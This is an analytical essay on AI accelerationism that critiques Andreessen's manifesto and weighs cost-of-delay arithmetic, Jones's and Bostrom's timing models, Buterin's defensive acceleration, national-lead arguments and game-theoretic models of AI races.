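His main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says reformers promised that it would deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and that the same banks are now much larger. They are larger, but that does not show that the act caused their growth. JPMorgan Chase, for example, took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008, before the act passed.

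The danger Andreessen describes is still real. Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so even a well-meant rule can favour incumbents. This is a good reason to apply rules only to the largest developers, but a weaker reason to have no rules, and it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen himself writes that the bootleggers exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right.

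His own motives are also open to suspicion, since his firm's funds hold stakes in companies that could gain from lighter regulation. He concedes that impugning people's motives is not enough, yet goes on to write that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". He links to a Stanford report as an example of people who take money to attack AI. Jacobs points out in notes on the essay that the Stanford researchers had found many benefits as well as causes for concern.

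### What a year's delay costs

The manifesto's most quoted passage is its claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that withholding AI that could have prevented deaths "is a form of murder". "Murder" is too strong a word, since by the same standard an investor who backs a video game when she could have backed a vaccine is also a murderer. But the underlying point is serious, because the deaths that occur while others wait for safer AI are as real as those AI causes.

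Andreessen offers no figures, but a rough calculation is easy. About 60 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion. If AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay costs 6 million lives. An AI that killed everyone would cost 8.2 billion. The delay therefore saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the probability of that outcome by more than

6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

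Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept a year's delay if the extra safety work would remove even a hundredth of that risk. In a 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, 38% of computer scientists gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 0.05% should reject the delay, because it would cause more deaths than it could prevent, even if it removed the risk completely.

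Andreessen is at the far end of the second group. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is not alive and wants nothing, any more than a toaster does. But a chess program also wants nothing and still beats human players. The danger depends on what a system does, whether or not it feels anything. Jacobs notes that Andreessen describes AI as "infinitely compassionate" when he lists its benefits but as mere code when he discusses its dangers.

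Andreessen also asks, fairly, what evidence would prove the worriers wrong, and many of them have answered poorly. But being unable to measure a risk precisely doesn't make it zero, and he would need it to be very close to zero to rule out every delay.

The calculation ignores wealth and all the illness that AI could relieve without preventing a death, both of which favour speed. A tenth may also be too low. If AI's medical benefits grow over time, a year's delay postpones every later stage by a year, so the world eventually loses a full year of benefits at their highest level. Even if AI eventually prevented every death, though, the figure would rise only to 0.73 percentage points. More important, a delay might not reduce the risk at all and could even raise it, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead or by postponing AI that would have protected people from some other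 catastrophe.

Other considerations missing from the calculation favour delay. It leaves out people not yet born. It also counts deaths rather than years of life, although most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill children too. If preventing a death adds 12 years to a life and the average person has 40 years left, the threshold falls to about 0.02 percentage points. A pause in training the most capable models also need not delay everything that saves lives. Doctors could keep adopting existing AI, and engineers could keep improving self-driving cars. If there is already a backlog of new drugs awaiting clinical trials, finding more of them a year sooner saves nobody until the backlog clears.

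### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, worked out what happens when wealth is part of the sum. In the simpler of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, but each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society must decide when to stop. Jones shows that it should go on until

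v(c) = g / δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 10. People should therefore use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

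How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling a rich person's consumption does her as much good as doubling a poor person's. The value of life then rises slowly, as 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich as they are today, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the value of life is 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. They should then stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all with either value of γ.

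Jones made up the risk figures for illustration, as he says himself. His second model avoids the need for them by asking what one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking, compared with ordinary growth of 2% a year:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
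| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The surprising figures for infinite consumption result from a limit on the value of a year of life. When γ is 2, that value cannot exceed 7 on a scale where an average American already has 6. Wealth can therefore add at most a sixth, and ordinary growth would provide some of that gain anyway. Longer lives are not subject to this limit because they add whole years, which are also what extinction takes away.

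The manifesto is largely about abundance: falling prices, cheap energy and unlimited intelligence. In Jones's model, abundance justifies only a small risk unless γ is close to 1, and much of the research in his field uses higher values. Better medicine is a far stronger reason to accept danger. But halving the death rate would be an extraordinary achievement, since in the model it would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

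Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts it from 7% to 3%, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. If 91% seems absurd, that is a reason to doubt how the model adds up welfare. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree.

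He also leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. A risk may be worth taking if the only alternative is to give up AI forever, but not worth taking this year if AI could be made safer first. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of waiting. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. In the corrected version, some pause is best under some assumptions.

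### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make AI risk a serious subject, with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2003 he had argued that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers what would be best for people alive now, and favours much faster development. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, since 170,000 people already die every day.

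He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

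That calculation offers a choice between now and never. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. This table gives the delay that would maximise years of life for people alive today:

| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
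| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In Bostrom's model, waiting is pointless if safety work achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works quickly. Long delays make sense only if it progresses slowly. The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year and safety work makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch an AI with a 50% risk.

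The shorter delays rest on a questionable simplification. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch. To give people 40 more years on average, he sets m₀ at 2.5% a year. That would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. People mostly die late in life, so a short delay costs fewer lives than his model implies. With today's actual death rate of 0.73%, a 20% starting risk and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the formula gives a delay of nearly 12 years instead of eight months. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, which would shorten the wait to perhaps ten years. A starting risk of 5% would still favour an immediate launch.

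Unlike the manifesto, Bostrom supports slowing down in some cases. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build a system capable of general intelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to be most productive just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them.

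He also lists ways in which a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work into military programmes, or become permanent. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

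The strongest doubts about Bostrom's argument concern what it leaves out. In the version of the paper he posted online for discussion, he warns that he has not counted the interests of future generations, and that counting them could change his conclusion. People alive today also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many parents would refuse a gamble that offered them centuries of life but put their children at a high risk of death. Bostrom replies that the old love their grandchildren but the young also love their grandparents, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. His reply covers affection between people now alive, but not their wish for humanity to continue after them.

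Bostrom identifies a way to reduce the conflict between speed and safety. If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, people would have much more time to make AI safe. He estimates that if they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could spend 50 years making AI safer at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today.

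## Defensive acceleration and other selective versions

Bostrom hopes that slower ageing would allow more time to make AI safer, which depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Vitalik Buterin has built his outlook on choosing which technologies to develop first. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he agrees that technology has done immense good and that even a decade's delay does great harm. But he thinks direction matters as well as speed, and that companies seeking profit will not find the best direction by themselves.

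He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he reduces it to two demands: people should build technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, and do so without giving central authorities more power.

### What counts as defence

Buterin says a technology favours attack if it makes it easier to act against other people's interests, and defence if it makes it easier to resist such acts. His biological examples, which mostly concern airborne disease, include air filters, cheap tests, wastewater monitoring, and vaccines that local laboratories could make from public instructions. He thinks the world could learn to produce a self-administered nasal spray vaccine within a month of a pandemic's first cases.

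In computing, he points to browsers that isolate programs from the rest of the machine, security chips in phones, and cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets someone prove that she is a citizen without revealing who she is. He treats information as a separate field because people often cannot agree on who the attacker is. People agree that someone who empties a stranger's digital wallet is a thief, but they disagree about which posts are misinformation. His favourite tool here is Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on Twitter (now X) when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

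Buterin also expects easy defence to make politics freer. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and if computers are secure, they have less reason to spy on everyone in search of hackers. He credits Switzerland's mountains with helping it keep its decentralised government. But castles were also excellent defences, and lords used them to dominate the peasants outside. Buterin himself cites castles as the kind of defence he does not want, and they show why he needs his second demand as well as his first.

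### Fear of the centre

OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees when Buterin wrote his first essay. He fears that similar tools would let 500 people rule a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and no ruler could watch everyone. Robot armies and automated surveillance could remove both limits.

He asked his followers on social media whether they would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI for a decade or have everyone wait ten years for it. In all nine versions of the question a majority chose to wait, and in seven the margin was at least two to one. The polls were small and his followers don't represent the general public, though people drawn to cryptocurrency might be expected to dislike delay.

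Buterin is also less confident than Verdon that many rival AIs would keep one another in check. Ethereum's users run several competing versions of its software so that a fault in one cannot bring down the network. The most popular version's share fell from over 70% to below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead too fast for anyone to restore the balance.

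### The older idea

Buterin says he is adapting differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective equipment to come before new biological weapons. He assumed that if research continues, people will eventually develop almost every important technology, so they may only be able to change the order.

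Bostrom's principle doesn't specify who should decide the order in which technologies are developed, so a world government could apply it. Buterin rules that out, partly because of Covid. He thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes that governments had paid for risky virus research that may have started the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

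### When better defences come too late

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said the world could build all these defences if it had fifty years, but superintelligence may be only six years away, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work.

His first answer is legal liability. He would start with the people who use an AI, since they decide what it does, and extend liability to the companies that deploy and develop it, since they can afford to pay. He also suggests holding owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The owner of a poorly secured data centre would then have a strong reason to fix its security beforehand.

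If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would stop working unless they received three weekly signatures from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would authorize either every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

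This is ingenious, but it gives the signatories a great deal of power. All three must sign, so anyone who captured or threatened one of them could shut down industrial AI everywhere. It also does nothing about chips already in use, and the effect would wear off. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, they would offset a 90% reduction in computing power in about two years, although researchers with so little hardware would probably find such methods more slowly. Buterin calls both of his measures temporary because he expects a laptop to do within about five years what takes a supercomputer now.

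### Choosing who goes faster

Others care more about who advances than about which technologies do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence by about the end of the decade and thought it would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage. He therefore wanted the American government to take charge of the work and to guard the weights and the research behind them like nuclear secrets. He argued that a lead of a year or two would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits, but that a lead of two months would be too short for either.

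Buterin objects that this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power, and would prefer limits that bind everyone equally. In 2023 he asked whether e/acc's enthusiasm for American weapons required betting that the United States would always act morally. Aschenbrenner's plan does at least include a point at which someone would slow down, but it depends on a lead, and leads are hard to keep, as the small gap between Chinese open-weight models and the best public closed ones suggests.

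Late in 2026 Buterin attacked a corporate version of the same plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had argued against urging employees to leave AI companies they consider reckless and to warn the public. He wanted to keep open what he called "plan C", in which the more careful companies race ahead, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, make it safe, and release it before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to cruder calls for American dominance, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys conclude that they should go faster.

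Buterin used one of Alexander's distinctions against him. Alexander had called reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for everybody. Buterin argued that a lead in AI is symmetric in this sense. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his practical objection that if several careful companies followed the plan, each might come to see the others as the threat. He would rather spread defensive AI tools widely, and has suggested splitting a powerful model's weights between countries so that no single organisation holds them all.

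Buterin's comparison is somewhat unfair to Alexander. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He and Buterin disagree about what to do if neither happens.

### Three hard cases

A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both sides, because a defender can repair a flaw and an attacker can exploit it. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that a defender and an attacker each have a probability p of finding any one of them. If the defender repairs everything she finds, the attacker is left with about

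100 × p × (1 − p)

flaws that he can use. That is 9 when p is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, 9 again at 90%, and 1 at 99%. The same steady improvement, available to both sides, therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. If both use the same model they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender, provided that she searches first and her repairs reach users. A browser maker can update most of its users within days. A hospital may have a scanner that nobody has updated for years. Whether such a model counts as defensive depends on its quality, on who gets it first and on whose machines are at stake.

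A protein-design tool proposes molecules that will attach to a chosen target. The result might be a medicine if the target is part of a virus, or a poison if it is part of a human nerve cell. Medicines have to go through trials and manufacturing before they help anyone, but poisoners can skip the trials, so a tool that speeds up both designs equally may still favour attack. Buterin noted in 2023 that a laboratory would already make a genetic sequence to order and ship it within five days. Screening those orders is a clearer example of defence than the design tool. An air filter is a better example still, because it works against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet and is of little use to an attacker.

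The open-weight general assistant is the hardest case because Buterin's two demands conflict there. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that owning a model instead of renting access to one could mean the difference between "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs", but concedes that nobody can turn criminals away from open weights. Buterin sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he thinks public weights would widen access to defensive tools and reduce the advantage of closed laboratories. The second reason concerns power and would hold even if open weights helped attackers somewhat more than defenders, so he would need to say how much safety he would give up to reduce that advantage.

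### Telling defence from attack in advance

Buterin accepts that some technologies do not fit his categories, and that a technology's role may change over time. He compares defence to freedom, which people can value without agreeing on every borderline case. This is a reasonable reply for someone deciding what to fund, because a donor can prefer air filters to research on deadlier viruses without classifying everything in between. It is much less useful to an official who has to decide which models a company may release.

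Even technologies that seem clearly defensive can help an attacker or stop giving protection. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles can attack first with less fear of retaliation, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such shields in 1972. Cryptography was central to Buterin's defensive programme in 2023, but by October 2026 he was warning that AI could weaken it, as Ishtiaque reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (2026). In early December, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described joint statements from American security agencies and from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz warns that AI will gain abilities that nobody thought to list beforehand, and that the consequences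 could be worse without a large American lead in closed models.

Cryptography is still defensive, but it depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard, and a model that gets better at mathematics in general may also get better at solving them. This limits how selectively anyone can speed up a general technology. Once a model exists, people have more choice about how to use it. Developers can give it to defenders before the public, and investors can fund defensive products. 80,000 Hours promoted a start-up programme that offered founders 12 weeks of living expenses to work on defensive technology, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Such programmes may produce good defences, but they do not slow the development of general models, so they work only if defenders can adapt faster than attackers.

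### Who does the choosing

E/acc supporters object that somebody has to decide what counts as defence, and that whoever decides gains the power Buterin wants to disperse. Buterin would spread the choice among engineers, donors, voters and companies. He cites as precedents the recovery of the ozone layer, which took an international treaty, and cheap solar panels, which took decades of deliberate funding. But in both cases people had years to respond to a harm they could already measure, and they may not have that chance with AI.

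He has also designed deep funding, a way to distribute money without a central committee. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a result, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of other projects. This makes it harder for insiders to steer money to their friends. Someone still has to select the jurors and the result they judge, but that is far less power than a licensing office would have. The objection is stronger against his hardware pause. It also applies to "Balance of Power", a later essay in which, according to *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he proposes making the diffusion of technology mandatory.

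In their debate on the a16z crypto podcast, Buterin and Verdon also discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration. According to a summary on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon argued that broad competition spreads power faster than any rule can concentrate it. Buterin argued that a single company or state in control of the best AI would be as dangerous as one with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

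Closed models have only a short lead over open ones, which gives Verdon some support. But only a few companies can afford to train such models, so power has spread only to those companies and to the people who use what they choose to publish. Leaving the decision to competition also sets a direction for the technology, even if no one person chooses it.

| Version | What it speeds up | Who controls it | Open weights |
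|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism (Verdon) | AI and energy use | Many competing developers | In favour |
| Techno-optimism (Andreessen) | Technology in general | Companies and markets | In favour |
| Differential technological development (Bostrom) | Protective technologies before dangerous ones | Left open | Depends on the risk |
| Defensive acceleration (Buterin) | Defensive and decentralising technologies | Many groups, with a shared emergency brake | Mostly in favour |
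| National lead (Aschenbrenner) | American frontier AI | The US government | Against, at the frontier |
| Company lead, or "plan C" (Alexander) | The most careful companies, if no pause is possible | Those companies | Closed while they keep their lead |

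## The argument that slowing down hands the race to a rival

Aschenbrenner's national lead and Alexander's "plan C" both rest on the argument accelerationists use most often in public. The argument is that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever we do, that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage, and that our rival would put that advantage to worse use than we would, so we must not slow down.

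"We" usually means the United States, and the rival is usually China. Andreessen made this argument at the end of his 2023 essay, borrowing Ronald Reagan's Cold War slogan "we win, they lose", and the federal AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Companies make the same argument about one another.

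The argument has a gap even if all its premises are true. Losing to a rival is bad, but racing is also dangerous because it leaves less time to make AI safe. The conclusion follows only if losing is worse than the extra danger from racing.

### Whether it is coming anyway, and whether a lead lasts

Somebody will probably build very powerful AI eventually if research continues, but the argument also requires that it be built soon, and by somebody a pause would not cover. Only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can afford to train the most capable models, so an agreement between the two governments could in principle cover them. Each developer also points to the others as the reason it cannot stop, so the claim that somebody will build it anyway is partly a prediction of what developers will do if they all believe that claim.

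Leads among released models have been short, with open-weight models about three months behind closed ones. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was also brief, lasting from the first US atomic test in 1945 to the first Soviet test in 1949, and it did not give the United States permanent dominance.

Accelerationists can answer that AI will break this pattern once it does most of the research that produces better AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models such a period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and three on the second. A rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top, so a lag no longer than today's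 would mean a very large gap in ability.

Whether such an advantage would last depends on what the leader could do in three months, and nobody has evidence from a comparable case. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead that long could be decisive, for example in war. But turning a brilliant model into factories and weapons might take longer than three months, and by then the rival would have such a model too.

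If a rival is three months behind, a leader that pauses for four months loses first place, as accelerationists warn. But if followers catch up that easily, the new leader can expect to lose first place just as quickly, so there is less reason to fear being second for a while.

### What China is racing for

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its later targets focus more on how widely AI is used. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for take-up of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices in this way is a different contest from being the first to build superintelligence.

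Some Chinese companies want to win the second contest. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. They have less hardware than their American competitors. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own chips, and he thought they were probably "many years behind". Moonshot has shown that a country years behind in chips can be only months behind in models.

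Xi Jinping's public position is more cautious than the American one. He called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and in November he urged the United States and China to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is weak evidence of what China would do if it led, because any country that is behind has an interest in rules that hold back the leader. Published plans cannot rule out a secret programme either. Still, the available evidence is consistent with a state that mostly wants industrial strength, with a few ambitious companies close behind the frontier. Americans who picture a single Chinese sprint toward superintelligence are assuming more than this evidence shows.

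The premise that China would put powerful AI to worse use than the United States would is easier to accept. China's government censors the press, jails dissidents and already watches its citizens closely. But the argument also depends heavily on how much worse China's use would be.

### Two developers and a prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. If both go slowly, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the chance of a disaster that ruins them both is 5%. If both race, each still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is 20%. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 12%.

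A developer that races alone therefore has an 88% chance of avoiding disaster and, if it does, a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 10. Its expected result is 0.88 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.92, plus 12% of the value it puts on a disaster. The table gives one developer's expected result under three sets of values.

| What the developer and its rival do | Disaster at 0 | Disaster at −60 | Disaster at −60, rival's victory at −5 |
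|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 4.75 | 1.75 | −0.63 |
| It races, the rival goes slowly | 7.92 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| It goes slowly, the rival races | 0.88 | −6.32 | −10.28 |
| Both race | 4.00 | −8.00 | −10.00 |

When a disaster counts as 0, no worse than losing, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival goes slowly, the developer gets 7.92 by racing and 4.75 by going slowly. If the rival races, it gets 4 by racing and 0.88 by going slowly. Both developers therefore race and get 4 each, although they would get 4.75 each if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

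When a disaster counts as −60, going slowly has the better expected payoff whether the rival goes slowly (1.75 against 0.72) or races (−6.32 against −8), so neither developer needs a treaty or any trust in the other to slow down. Going slowly becomes the better choice once a disaster is roughly four to four and a half times as bad as the prize is good. Beliefs about probability matter just as much. A developer that accepted the −60 but thought all the disaster probabilities were ten times too high would race, because it would expect 8.17 rather than 4.68 if the rival went slowly and 3.70 rather than 0.27 if the rival raced. Two companies facing the same facts can therefore disagree about whether restraint is in their own interest.

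The last column adds the premise that the rival is worse. If each developer counts the other's victory as a loss of 5, half the size of the gain from its own victory, racing is again the better choice in both cases, even with a disaster at −60. Both then race and end up at −10, whereas mutual restraint would have given them −0.63. Hostility can therefore bring back the race among people who take the danger seriously, and it does so in the case where racing harms them most.

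### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which covers the effect of hostility more generally. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

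A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, their own included. A team that gives up a little safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also wins one time in *n* anyway, and on those occasions the lost safety costs it ε. The gain and the cost balance when

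s = μ / (en),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both make it worse. A higher μ makes it better, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

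| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay in front. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on μ.

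Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

The result on enmity is awkward for the argument about China. Politicians who persuade the public that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe raise enmity (*e*), and in this model that makes a real catastrophe more likely. The model has obvious limits, though. It assumes that teams choose their precautions once and never react to one another afterwards. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a safer AI system may also be easier to sell.

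### What newer models add

Later economists let the players react, or ask how much of a race comes from rivalry. Their results depend heavily on how they treat the disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the contest between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses alone loses security, so both cut safety to the minimum. But because the formula contains only the two capabilities, a catastrophe that hit both countries would not reduce the security of either. The formula therefore builds in a race, much as the example does in the column where a disaster counts as 0.

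*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they pace themselves, because racing is no longer an equilibrium (at least one firm would do better by holding back). In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

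Suppose two firms start level with safety research, and their profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. Both would prefer mutual pacing if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. They might still fail to sustain it, since each may gain by breaking away. Faster safety research helps, but it does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when it advances almost as fast as the firms can.

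Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, pacing becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival notices. The two results are compatible because the models differ. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, and knowing that a rival is close makes it reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond to one another's moves, so each needs to see what the other is doing. AI companies can also respond to one another, and they do keep models in-house before releasing them, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

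In Gan's model, a race between three laboratories lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that sets one research speed for all three to maximise their joint payoff lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. Requiring every laboratory to put 25% of its computing power into safety, without limiting speed, would leave the chance at about 54%. Each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. A single laboratory that adopts the slower speed achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. This supports one part of the accelerationist argument, that restraint by one company does little, but it also strengthens the case for a binding agreement.

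These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted the strength of the competition until racing laboratories chose to spend half their computing power on research. His finding that rivalry causes most of the racing therefore depends partly on that assumption, and the share he attributes to it falls from 65% to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. (Gan also considers laboratories that share all their findings at once, which bears on the dispute over open models.)

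His most important assumption is that people use extra time for safety research, and that a year of this research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If safety research achieved nothing and merely having a powerful model in use were dangerous, going slower would add danger, because people would be exposed to it for longer. An accelerationist would have a stronger case against pacing by disputing this assumption than by citing competition with China.

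### Whether believing in a race creates one

In the worked example, each developer has the same best choice whatever its rival does. A small change to the assumptions makes that choice depend on the rival. A disaster still counts as −60 and enmity is ignored, but a single racer now creates nearly all the danger, so one developer racing alone brings an 18% probability of disaster instead of 12%. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly is better, with a payoff of 1.75 compared with −3.42 for racing. If the rival races, racing is better, with a payoff of −8 compared with −9.98 for going slowly, because holding back no longer prevents much of the danger.

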